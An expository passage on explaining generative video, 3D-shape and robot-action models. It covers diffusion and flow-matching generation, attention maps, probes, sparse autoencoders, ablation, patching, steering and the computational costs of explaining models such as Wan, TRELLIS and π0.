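# Explaining AI models that generate video, 3D shapes and actions

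## How video, 3D and action models generate, and the main ways of explaining them

Explainable AI is the study of methods that help people understand why an AI model produced a particular output, or how the model works as a whole. Researchers developed many of these methods for classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph or loan application and return a label. Explanations of classifiers usually identify the parts of the input that led to the label. Generative models produce much larger outputs than a label. In a survey of the field, *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) argued that these models make explanation more necessary because people control them through prompts and need a way to check the results for errors. The survey focuses on text and images.

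Researchers have since tried to apply the same methods to models that generate video, three-dimensional shapes and the movements of robots. They disagree about where an explanation of such a model should come from. Some start with the prompt and try to match its words to parts of the output. Others trace the output to the training data, or to the activity inside the network while it generates. A fourth approach is to have the model generate an explanation of its output in words. Judging between these approaches requires some knowledge of how the models generate and of the tools researchers use to examine them.

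### Generating from noise

Most current video and 3D generators, and many robot models, start with random noise and turn it into an output over a series of steps. Diffusion models established this design. During training, a program adds random noise to a clean example, such as a photograph, and the network has to estimate the added noise.

In the denoising diffusion probabilistic model of 2020, the version that Schneider describes, the noise enters in many small steps. Each step shrinks the current values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). Gaussian steps add up to another Gaussian, so a single formula gives the result of the first $t$ of them:

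$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

In this formula $x$ is the clean example, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that the example gradually disappears. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, receives the noisy version, the step number and a condition $c$ such as a text prompt. The usual training loss is the squared error of its estimate, averaged (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$) over examples, noise and steps:

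$$L_{\text{denoising}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

Generation works in reverse, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a portion of it, and the cycle repeats until the output is clean. Each pass of the network is called a denoising step.

Many newer models use a close relative called flow matching, which replaces the schedule of shrinking and adding with a straight line between noise and data:

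$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

Time now runs from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. Along the line $x_t$ changes at the constant rate $x-\epsilon$, the velocity, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

*Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of open video models, gives the loss in this form. To generate an output, the program starts from noise and takes steps of size $\delta$ in the predicted direction, $x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. One large step is generally not enough, because the paths between many different pairs of example and noise pass through the same noisy point. The network can only learn their average velocity there, so the program has to correct the direction as the output takes shape.

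Papers differ on which way time runs, and the sign of the velocity depends on that direction. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely studied robot model, gives a target with the opposite sign to the one its own sampling rule requires. *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which works with models of the same type, gives a target whose sign matches the sampling rule. The number of steps also varies. To generate a robot movement, *π0* uses 10 steps, *ACG* uses 16, and *FLARE* (2025), a robot-learning paper, reports 4. TRELLIS, the 3D generator introduced in *Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (Xiang, Lv and colleagues, 2024), uses 50.

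Many systems also amplify the condition. Under classifier-free guidance the network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one ($\emptyset$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$v_{\text{guided}} = (1+\lambda)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \lambda\,v_\theta(x_t,t,\emptyset)$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Park and colleagues point out that in visual generation this often leads to unrealistic, less varied samples, and that in robot models guidance on the language instruction is often unstable. Choosing $\lambda$ also complicates explaining an output by its prompt, because part of a word's effect comes from the value a user or developer chose.

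### Latents, tokens and attention

Generating pixels directly would take a lot of computation, so these systems usually generate in a compressed form called the latent. An encoder turns a video or shape into this much smaller block of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into a video or shape. Together they usually form a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to reproduce its input while keeping the latents close to a simple known distribution. All denoising happens in the latent, and only the decoder produces the pixels or surfaces that people see.

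The denoising network is now usually a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and the combination is called a diffusion transformer. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. Black and colleagues define a token as an input or output slot along the sequence. The slot can hold a discrete item, such as a piece of a word, or a continuous one, such as an image patch or a robot action. Each token has a list of numbers, called its activations, that every layer updates.

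Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors from each token's activations, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens available to it, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. The mixture then goes into the token's activations. For example, if a video token covers a patch of a running dog's leg, and its query matches the keys of the patches that cover the same leg a moment earlier, most of the information it receives comes from those patches. The full table of weights is called the attention map. A layer has several attention "heads" that work in parallel, each with its own map.

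In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the sequence the network is generating. In cross-attention, only the queries come from that sequence, while the keys and values come from an outside condition. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *MorphAny3D* for a 3D generator conditioned on a picture of the object. In a text-to-video model, the condition is the prompt, so cross-attention is an obvious place to look for the prompt's influence.

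### Video

*Vorch-Human* (2026), a paper on generating human figures, describes Latte as a pioneer of text-to-video diffusion transformers and lists HunyuanVideo, Wan and Seedance among the systems that scaled up the design. These models generate only the visuals, and a separate model produces any sound.

Wan is a convenient example because its weights are open. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) builds on the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 and calls the Wan series one of the most popular open-source frameworks for video generation. Wan2.1 consists of a VAE, a diffusion transformer, and a text encoder that turns the prompt into 512 tokens.

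The VAE compresses a clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in both height and width, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. It compresses the first frame only in space, so it can also handle still images. The transformer then groups each 2 × 2 square of positions into one token. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels becomes 21 latent frames of 45 × 80 tokens, or 75,600 tokens. After the first latent frame, each token covers 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. Each attention head in each layer has a self-attention map with one weight for every pair of tokens, or about 5.7 billion entries. The cross-attention map between the same clip and its prompt has about 39 million.

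Each denoising step updates all the frames of the clip together, so every frame exists in a rough state before any frame is finished.

The text Wan was trained on also affects how it responds to prompts. Its developers found the descriptions that came with many images and videos too simple, so they trained a captioning model to write a detailed one for each item in the dataset. Wan therefore learned to connect a word such as "gallop" with a pattern of motion largely from connections the captioning model had already made.

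### 3D shapes

A digital 3D object has no single standard form. A game may need a mesh (a surface of joined polygons). Other uses call for 3D Gaussians (a cloud of soft coloured blobs) or a radiance field (a function that gives the colour and density at each point in space). TRELLIS generates one latent, and separate decoders turn it into any of these forms.

Xiang and colleagues define the latent on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, or voxels. Most of the cells are empty. The active voxels are the ones that the object's surface crosses, on average about 20,000 of the 262,144, and each of them carries a short vector:

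$$z = \{(z_i, p_i)\}_{i=1}^{L}$$

The positions $p_i$ outline the object coarsely, and the vectors $z_i$ hold the finer shape and appearance of the nearby surface. TRELLIS generates the two in separate stages.

The first stage determines which voxels are active. A flow-matching transformer generates a compressed grid, and a decoder expands it into the full grid, marking each voxel as active or inactive. The compressed grid has 16 × 16 × 16 positions with 8 numbers at each, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026). In the second stage, another flow-matching transformer generates the vectors for the active voxels. Both transformers receive the text or picture through cross-attention.

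A user can keep the voxels of a finished object and rerun the second stage with a different prompt, which changes the details but not the overall shape. *Beyond Prompts* reports that changes to the second stage mostly affect texture and alter the geometry only slightly. Someone trying to explain why a generated chair has three legs would therefore have to start with the first stage, but could look to the second to explain the wood grain.

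*Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented the successor, TRELLIS.2, which generates an object in three stages: the active voxels, the geometry within them, and the material (colour, metallic quality, roughness and opacity). The model has about 4 billion parameters and needs only about 9,600 latent tokens for an object at a resolution of 1024 × 1024 × 1024. It encodes shape and material directly into latents, whereas the first TRELLIS derives its latents from features that an existing image model extracted from rendered views of each object. TRELLIS.2 mainly improves generation from pictures, so research on text prompts, including *Beyond Prompts*, still uses the first TRELLIS.

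### Robot actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and generates movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that treats movements like words. At each control step it outputs seven tokens, which *SCALE* (2026), a later paper that builds on the model, lists as three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each token selects one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range of movements in the training data after the most extreme 1% at each end is removed. If the remaining movements in one direction ran from −2 to +2 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. OpenVLA's developers replaced the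 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these bins, then trained the network to predict the next token, as in an ordinary language model, without any denoising.

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates by flow matching. It joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to an "action expert", a separate set of 300 million weights for the robot's state and movements. The inputs are two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The output is an action chunk of 50 future actions, generated together in 10 denoising steps. At 50 actions per second, the highest rate that Black and colleagues report, a chunk covers one second of movement. The flow-matching loss is the one given above, with the action chunk in place of $x$ and the observation in place of $c$.

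Each action in the chunk has its own token, which attends to the tokens for earlier and later actions, the images and the instruction. The program computes the keys and values for the images and the instruction once and reuses them in all 10 steps. *FLARE* instead alternates layers of self-attention among the action tokens with layers of cross-attention to the images and text. A researcher tracing the instruction's influence would therefore have to look in different places in the two models.

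The meaning of a token also depends on the model. In OpenVLA, each action token represents a single value, such as the gripper value. π0-FAST, a variant of π0, also outputs discrete tokens, but *SCALE* explains that it first rewrites the whole chunk of actions as a sum of waves, then merges common combinations into single tokens. As a result, the number of tokens varies, and a token need not correspond to a single joint or moment.

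Newer models in the family keep the action expert and enlarge it. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a version with an 860-million-parameter action expert and a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. This version also produces intermediate text that names the next sub-task, less often than it produces actions. In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues introduced a further model in *π0.7*. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the actions the robot has just executed, instead of from noise, and learning to transform them into the next ones.

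After the robot has carried out some or all of a chunk of actions, its cameras record the changed scene, and the model uses the new images to generate the next chunk. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the next input. A video or 3D generator produces its output once and doesn't receive it as input unless a user feeds it back in.

### Tools that observe a model

Researchers can examine a model by recording what happens in an ordinary run, or by changing something and comparing the results. Attention maps are an example of the first approach. Researchers typically pick one part of the output and plot where its cross-attention weights fall. Sun and colleagues did this for the part of a 3D latent that forms an object's head, and found that the weights fell on the head in the input picture.

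Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One common method uses gradients, which measure how fast a chosen output quantity would change if a pixel or a word's vector changed slightly. For example, if a robot is told to pick up a red cup, the gradients of the arm's forward movement with respect to the camera pixels form a heat map over the image. The map may be brightest on the cup or on an irrelevant sticker on the table. Another method covers patches of the image one at a time and reruns the model each time. It produces the same kind of scores, but it counts as an intervention because it changes the input.

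A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To find out whether a VLA represents the height of its gripper, a researcher could collect activations from many moments when the height is known, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest. Accurate predictions show that the activations encode the height in a form that a simple model can extract, but the height could still be a by-product that no later layer uses.

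With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding candidates without that decision. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and rewrites a token's activations $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, and for any one token nearly all of the strengths $f_j$ are zero. Researchers call the entries of the dictionary features. In a video model, one feature might be active on tokens that show moving water and hardly any others. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, so the name is a guess, and a feature that seems to stand for water may turn out to respond to glitter. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for image diffusion models, automates part of this work. It prints a card of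 top examples for each feature and counts the dead features.

Influence functions help trace an output to its training data. Suppose a video model generates a convincing splash, and someone wants to know which training clips contributed to it. The direct test is to retrain the model without each clip in turn, which is impractical with millions of clips. An influence function instead uses the trained model's gradients to estimate how the output, or the loss on it, would change if one training example were given more or less weight. It therefore estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. The results can differ from those of a search for similar clips, because a clip that looks just like the output may have little influence if the model could learn the same thing from a thousand others.

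### Tools that intervene on a model

Ablation removes or disables part of a network and checks what goes missing from the output. Park and colleagues did this in robotics, although their aim was better performance, not explanation. They took a VLA with eight self-attention layers in its action generator and, in three of them, replaced the attention map with the identity, so that each action token drew only on itself. The actions in a chunk then lost their coordination with one another. Park and colleagues used this impaired version much as classifier-free guidance uses the empty prompt, pushing each denoising step away from it, and average success over simulated and physical tasks rose from 38.8% to 53.6%. The evidence about what the self-attention does is the loss of coordination, not the higher success rate, which shows that steering away from the impaired version is useful.

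Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another. A researcher might generate two clips from the same starting noise, one with the prompt "a ball rolls to the left" and one with "a ball rolls to the right", then repeat the first run with one layer's activations copied from the second. If the ball now rolls to the right, that layer carries the direction of motion, at least at the denoising steps where the activations were copied. If nothing changes, the information may be elsewhere, or later layers may restore it from another source. The two runs must share the same starting noise because otherwise the clips would differ in many other ways.

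Steering changes activations along a chosen direction in order to change the output. In its simplest form the program adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activations during generation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

The direction can be an SAE feature, the direction that a probe reads, or the average difference between activations under two contrasting sets of prompts. For a robot, one could subtract the average activations in slow demonstrations from those in fast ones, add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the arm speeds up. Prakash and colleagues tried a more elaborate variant on an image generator. Using about 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without spectacles, they trained an edit to the cross-attention activations that was meant to put spectacles on any subject. It worked reliably for only some prompts, and the best place to apply it varied by character. They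 also observe that a diffusion system offers many more places to intervene than a language model does, because it has several components and runs the denoising network many times.

Ablation and steering support different conclusions. If an effect disappears when a part is disabled, the network needed that part for the effect. If steering along a direction produces the effect, that direction is enough to produce it, but the network may not rely on it in ordinary runs. Both methods can mislead. Steering with a large $\alpha$ pushes activations to levels that never occur in normal use, and the output may then degrade for reasons that have little to do with the question. Ablating a part can show no effect because another part does the same job and makes up for the loss.

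### Faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. A heat map centred on the cup will look right to nearly everyone, but it is unfaithful if the robot would make the same movement with the cup removed. The same standard applies to a list of influential training clips, the name of an SAE feature and a sentence that the model writes about itself.

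Faithfulness concerns causes, so testing it usually requires an intervention, and the choice of intervention determines what the test can show. For example, a VLA might write "moving left to avoid the glass" and then move left. The experimenter removes the glass and runs the model again from the same position. If the arm still moves left, the sentence gave the wrong reason. If the arm goes straight, the glass did matter, but the sentence may not have affected the movement, since the camera image could have produced both independently. To test whether the sentence had an effect, the experimenter has to leave the glass in place and change the sentence.

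## What has to change when an explanation method is applied to video, 3D shapes or actions

Schneider's April 2024 survey included text-to-video, text-to-3D and action-generating systems among its examples of generative AI. However, none of his search phrases mentioned video, 3D or robots. He searched Google Scholar between 15 February and 15 March 2024 with phrases such as "explainability transformer" and "explainability diffusion model". In his research agenda, he called explanation methods for video, 3D content and actions "urgently needed".

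Researchers have since published work on explaining models in all three areas, most of it in 2025 and 2026. It ranges from attention maps of video models to features inside robot policies.

The main obstacle, which Schneider also described, is that a generated output contains a decision for each of its aspects, whereas a classifier's label is in some sense a single decision. He wrote that it was unclear which aspects an explanation should cover, even for text and images.

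### Choosing a number to explain

Most explanation methods, including gradients and activation patching, work on a single number. In a classifier this is usually the score of the predicted label. A clip of a car turning left has no such score, so the researcher has to define one.

Let $G(c,\epsilon)$ be the clip that a model generates from prompt $c$ and starting noise $\epsilon$, and let $g$ be a measure that turns a clip into a number. For the prompt "a red car turns left", $g$ could be the share of red pixels or the distance the car moves sideways. The word "red" should matter most for the first measure and "left" for the second. The effect of changing the prompt to $c'$ also has two versions:

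$$\Delta_{\text{clip}} = g(G(c,\epsilon)) - g(G(c',\epsilon))$$

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[g(G(c,\epsilon)) - g(G(c',\epsilon))\big]$$

Removing a word from the prompt can have a different effect on one clip than it has on average over many starting noises. Suppose a car turns left half the time without the word "left" in the prompt. For a starting noise that produces a left turn anyway, removing the word changes nothing, even though it has a large effect on average.

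One way to avoid choosing a property is to measure how far the whole output moves. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, did this for language models and for image editors that follow written instructions. Her method, gSMILE, makes altered versions of a prompt and measures the distance $\Delta_j$ between the original output and the output of each version. It then fits a simple linear model, in which $z_j$ records the words in version $j$ and the weight $w_j$ is larger for versions closer to the original:

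$$\min_{\theta_0,\theta}\ \sum_j w_j\,\big(\theta_0 + \theta^\top z_j - \Delta_j\big)^2$$

The coefficients $\theta$ give each word a score. With the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the edited images were snowy only when the altered prompt kept the word "snowing". The method needs only prompts and outputs, so it would also run on a video model. But the distance between two outputs doesn't show what kind of change occurred. A clip in which the car becomes blue and one in which it turns right may be equally far from the original.

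The training loss can also serve as the number. *YoCausal* (2026) tests how well 13 open video models handle cause and effect by recording each model's denoising error on existing videos at each noise level. This takes much less compute than generating clips. However, the error describes how well the network predicts an existing video, and what matters for that prediction may differ from what matters when the network starts from pure noise.

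A second model can score a more specific property. *Wan* used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to answer questions about generated clips and find violations of physics, such as objects passing through each other. A researcher could explain that score, but Qwen2-VL's mistakes would affect the explanation. A gradient would also pass through Qwen2-VL before reaching the video model, so part of the resulting heat map could reflect the parts of the clip that affect Qwen2-VL's answers.

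### The extra axis of denoising steps

A classifier produces its label in one pass through the network, but a video model may need 50 passes to produce a clip, and an explanation can cover all of them or just one. To compute the gradient of a finished clip, the program has to work backwards through every pass, either keeping the activations from all 50 in memory or recomputing them. The gradient of a single pass takes far less computation, but the explanation may depend on which pass the researcher picks.

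Wan's developers found two patterns that could help a researcher choose which steps to examine. Within one layer, the attention outputs at different steps are very similar, so a few steps may be enough to represent the rest. In the later steps, the network also gives similar outputs with and without the prompt, which suggests that most of the prompt's direct influence comes earlier. But the developers were trying to save computation, and they used a validation set to select the steps at which they could safely reuse results. A researcher who picks other steps can't assume that their outputs are similar enough to represent the rest.

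The same shortcut can spoil an experiment. With it switched on, Wan calculates attention only every few steps and reuses the stored result in between. Patching the attention calculation at a skipped step would have no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that attention doesn't matter at that step.

Some versions of a model have very few steps to examine. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) reports preliminary work on versions of MiniMax H3, an open video model, that generate in two or four steps. Developers make such versions by distillation, training a model to reproduce in a few steps what the original does in many. A finding about step 30 of the original model has no direct counterpart in the distilled versions.

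### Size and cost

An 81-frame clip at 832 × 480 pixels lasts about five seconds at 16 frames per second, the rate used in Wan's early video training. Wan's compression and 2 × 2 patches turn the clip into 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 tokens, so one head's self-attention map has about 1.07 billion entries. *RGBX-Next* (2026), a paper on rendering with video models, calls this degree of compression typical of recent models.

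The total number of map entries depends on the number of heads and layers. *Alice v1* (2026) describes a video transformer with 14 billion parameters, the same patch size, and 40 layers with 32 heads each. In such a model, the maps have 34 billion entries per layer, 1.37 trillion across all layers, and about 69 trillion over 50 steps. At two bytes per entry, the maps for one five-second clip would fill 137 terabytes. Classifier-free guidance would double that because it runs the network twice per step.

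Efficient attention code computes the self-attention map in small blocks and discards them, so a researcher has to decide in advance which rows to recover. The cross-attention maps are 64 times smaller with the 512 prompt tokens that Wan uses, or about 2 terabytes for the whole run.

Probes and sparse autoencoders use activations instead of maps. Alice v1 has 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so saving every layer's output at each of 50 steps would take about 540 gigabytes per clip. Averaging the activations over all the tokens takes far less space but may lose the information the researcher wanted.

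Some of these figures are much smaller for H3. MiniMax, its developer, lists 16-fold compression in each spatial direction, and after patching each token covers 32 × 32 pixels over as many as four frames. The same clip becomes 21 × 15 × 26 = 8,190 tokens, and one head's map of the video has about 67 million entries, 16 times fewer than before. The map is also coarser. A single token can contain an entire distant face, in which case no attention map can separate the eyes from the mouth. H3 also processes text, video and sound in a single stream, so it has no separate cross-attention map. To find the prompt's influence, a researcher has to pick out the connections between text and video tokens.

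Methods that alter the prompt store nothing inside the network, but they must generate a new clip each time. In *映画制作の実用ツールとしてみた動画生成 / Seedance2.5かMiniMaxH3か?*, the columnist and programmer 清水 (2026) reported that a five-second H3 clip initially took about 15 minutes to generate on his equipment. Within a week of the release, users had published an add-on that reduces the number of steps, and the time fell to about five minutes. He also mentions a report of 19 seconds on a high-end graphics card for a clip at 864 × 480 pixels with six steps. For commercial models, *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026), from the technology outlet 爱范儿, gives a list price of 0.5 yuan per second at 1080p for Sand.ai's MAGI-2 and about ten times as much for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. The estimates below multiply these figures by 1,000.

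| How the clip is made | One five-second clip | 1,000 altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| H3 at release, the columnist's equipment | 15 minutes | 10.4 days |
| H3 with the add-on, the same equipment | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| H3 with six steps, high-end card | 19 seconds | 5.4 hours |
| MAGI-2, list price | 2.5 yuan | 2,500 yuan |
| Seedance 2.5, list price | about 25 yuan | about 25,000 yuan |

These totals assume one starting noise per prompt. Averaging over ten would multiply them by ten. Dehghani mostly used 30 altered prompts and timed her method with 60, which would be feasible in every row of the table. But gSMILE fits one coefficient per word plus a constant, so a 100-word prompt needs at least 101 versions to determine all the coefficients.

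Most ways of reducing the computation or memory needed also change the model. The add-on alters the weights. *Running a 20B Video Diffusion Transformer on Consumer Hardware* (2026) describes running H3, with its weights rounded to 8 bits, on an Apple computer with 64 GiB of memory. Peak memory was the limiting factor even without recording activations. An explanation found on a faster or smaller version may not hold for the original, so a researcher who wants to apply it to the original needs to repeat at least part of the experiment there.

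### Separating motion from appearance

An explanation method from image research can show why a frame contains a horse without showing why the horse gallops. Appearance and motion can vary independently. On the benchmark that Wan's developers built, their small model scored higher than their large one for amount of motion (0.468 against 0.415) but lower for image quality (0.596 against 0.640).

The benchmark measures motion by optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. Flow mostly ignores colour and texture, so it is a reasonable starting point for $g$. But it also rises when the camera pans across a motionless landscape. Wan's developers dealt with a similar problem in their training data by putting clips with mostly camera movement in a separate category and sampling them much less often. A researcher who wants to explain a gallop also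 has to separate it from camera movement, for example by subtracting the movement of the background.

Freezing the clip is a simple check. If repeating a single frame 81 times leaves the chosen number almost unchanged, the number measures appearance.

The training loss doesn't separate appearance from motion because it adds up errors over the whole latent. *DyLoMo-DiT* (2026) started a video model from the weights of an image model, with no new parameters. The longer the image model had trained, the lower the video model's loss, although the extra training used only still images. Better knowledge of how things look could fully explain the improvement. An influence score based on this loss may therefore rank clips from which the model learned a texture above those from which it learned a movement. One possible correction is to weight the gradients towards moving parts of the picture.

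Compression also limits how finely an explanation can divide time. Wan's four-frame tokens each cover a quarter of a second at 16 frames per second, so a blink can begin and end inside one token. An attention map can then connect the word "blinks" to the right place and moment, but not separately to the eye closing or opening.

### Choosing the unit of a shape

Attribution methods for photographs usually score pixels or patches, and people can see at once what a highlighted patch contains. For a 3D shape, there are several possible units to score, and the choice affects what an explanation can show.

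The smallest unit of a 3D shape that an explanation can score is a point on the surface or a single voxel. Removing one of the roughly 20,000 active voxels in a TRELLIS object rarely makes a visible difference. Scores for individual voxels are likely to be noisy, and a user who wonders why a chair has three legs would have to work out the answer from about 20,000 of them.

A part, such as a leg, fits the question much better. However, the latent doesn't label its parts, so the researcher has to divide the finished object with another program or by hand. This is a problem when the researcher wants to explain a missing leg, because there is no fourth leg to select.

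Researchers can apply image explanation methods to a 3D object with little change by rendering it as a picture from a chosen viewpoint. The heat map then covers only the visible surfaces, and a heat map from another viewpoint can differ for the same part of the object. Averaging over many viewpoints helps with the outside of the object, but no viewpoint shows a sealed cavity.

The researcher can also divide space into regions, such as small cubes. This works well with the compressed grid from TRELLIS's first stage. Each position in the grid covers 4 × 4 × 4 voxels, so patching one position changes a known region. A region may contain half a leg and a piece of the seat, or no surface at all. To explain the missing leg, the researcher would have to examine these empty regions.

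The choice of $g$ depends on the unit. For a part, $g$ could be whether the part is present, and for a whole object it could be the number of connected pieces, which rises when a leg comes loose. Ablation is harder to define for a 3D shape than for a photograph, where a program can cover a patch with grey. Deleting a region of a shape leaves an unusual hole, and the model may respond to the hole as much as to the missing material.

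### Actions in a closed loop

A robot model outputs few numbers compared with a video model, but how much they matter depends on what happens next. Moving two millimetres to the left can determine whether the robot grasps a cup or knocks it over, or it can make no difference.

Let $o_k$ be what the cameras see before chunk $k$, $a_k$ the chunk of actions and $c$ the instruction. The model generates the actions, and the world, written $W$, determines the next observation:

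$$a_k = G(o_k, c, \epsilon_k), \qquad o_{k+1} = W(o_k, a_k)$$

The instruction affects the second chunk directly and through the scene, which the first chunk has changed. Suppose a researcher replaces "pick up the red cup" with "pick up the cup" and compares two runs. If both runs start from the same noise, any difference in the first chunk comes from the instruction. By the tenth chunk, the arm may be in a different position, so a difference could come from the missing word or from the new camera image. A gradient from the final outcome back to the instruction would have to pass through $W$, which is impossible on a physical robot.

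To test a change, researchers can replay recorded images and look only at the next chunk of actions. This is quick and isolates the direct effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect matters for the task. They can also let the robot finish the task with and without the change and compare success rates. This measures the effect on the task, but it takes many trials. If a robot succeeds about half the time and each condition gets 50 trials, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 556 trials per condition, which at one minute per trial is more than 18 hours of robot time in total.

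Schneider distinguished between explaining a single output and explaining an entire interaction, and found no existing technique aimed explicitly at explaining interactions. He was thinking mainly of conversations between people and models, but the same problem arises with a robot that acts on its surroundings, even when no person is involved.

### Access to weights and training data

Schneider sorted methods by the access they require. With black-box access, a researcher can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see inside the model. White-box access means complete access to the model, its training data and its training procedure, and grey-box access covers the range between the two. Most of the methods he reviewed needed white-box access. Methods that alter inputs can work without it, but he expected their explanations to be coarser and less accurate.

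Under this definition, even models that people call open are usually grey boxes. Wan's developers released its code and weights, so anyone can read its attention maps or patch its activations. But its training data consisted of billions of images and videos, some from internal copyrighted sources, so an outsider can't search all of it for the clips from which the model learned to generate a splash.

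H3 is more open than its strongest competitors, but parts of it are closed. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*, MiniMax withheld the module for 2K resolution and the component that translates prompts and reference material into a structured format. 清水 reports that H3's licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States unless the user obtains a separate agreement. This could keep many research groups from using it. 清水 also notes that Alibaba announced newer versions of Wan without releasing their weights.

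Open weights may also be too large to use. MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, according to 量子位 in *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). When the model launched in November 2026, Sand.ai said it planned to release the weights as soon as possible. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 480 gigabytes, and saved activations would need more space.

The closed component that translates H3's prompts matters because the video model receives its output instead of the user's words. Wan has a similar step, but its developers described it openly. A language model rewrites short prompts to resemble the descriptions in the training data. In one example, a user asks for a Viking warrior fighting a mammoth, and the rewritten prompt adds a horned helmet that the user never mentioned. The rewriting therefore explains why the Viking wears horns. With a closed service, the user may never see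 the rewritten prompt, and an attribution to the user's own words could credit "Viking" for a detail that the language model added.

### Porting old methods or deriving new ones

In his agenda, Schneider recommended both adapting older explanation methods to generative models and deriving new ones. He treated adaptation mainly as a computational problem. His example was SHAP, which scores each input feature by its average contribution over many combinations of features. Researchers had already adapted it to transformers. For new methods, he saw mechanistic interpretability as promising but difficult, since it means working out what the components of a network do and how they fit together.

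Faster computation would make gSMILE practical for long video prompts, but researchers would still need a way to separate a gallop from the horse and to decide what counts as a unit of a chair. However, many of the changes described above adapt old tools rather than replace them, such as applying gradients to optical flow. Researchers therefore disagree more about where an explanation should come from than about whether the old tools need changes.

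Some people explain a model's output by the prompt, and they expect attention maps, which link words to parts of an image, to do the same for video. Others want to find the training examples that taught the model to produce the output. A third group accepts only explanations based on the activity inside the model, because that is where a researcher can find and change the steps that led to the output. A fourth group wants the model to state its reasons in words, which anyone can read without access to its weights.

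## The view that attention maps carry over from images to video

The user of a video generator writes the prompt and can change it, so the user can act on an explanation based on its words. If a dog appears too early in a clip, the user will want to know which words made it appear.

The design of the models also favours this approach. *AttentionBender* (2026), a creative experiment that manipulates Wan's cross-attention, describes cross-attention as the point where the meaning of the prompt connects to visual structure. The model already computes the attention weights, so getting them doesn't require training a second model. Each word has a weight at every position in every latent frame, and a program can lay these weights over the clip as a moving heat map. Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, argue that attention maps are popular because people can read them directly, not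 because attention is the most important part of the network.

Researchers have also used this approach on images, where the 2022 method DAAM makes a heat map for each word of a prompt. According to *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026), DAAM averages the cross-attention maps over all heads and all denoising steps. Researchers can do much the same for video by adding an axis for time.

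### From scores to a curve over time

In cross-attention, each video token $v$ has a query $q_v$ and each word $i$ has a key $k_i$. The layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. This gives a score for each word. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 across the prompt:

$$A_{v,i} = \frac{\exp(q_v \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_v \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

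Suppose the prompt has three words, "dog", "runs" and "grass", and their scores for one video token are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the token draws mostly on "dog".

These weights come from a single head in a single layer. Schiber, Lindenbaum and Schwartz (2025), in *TempoControl*, average them over all $H$ heads and $L$ layers at denoising step $t$:

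$$\bar A^t_{v,i} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{t,\ell,h}_{v,i}$$

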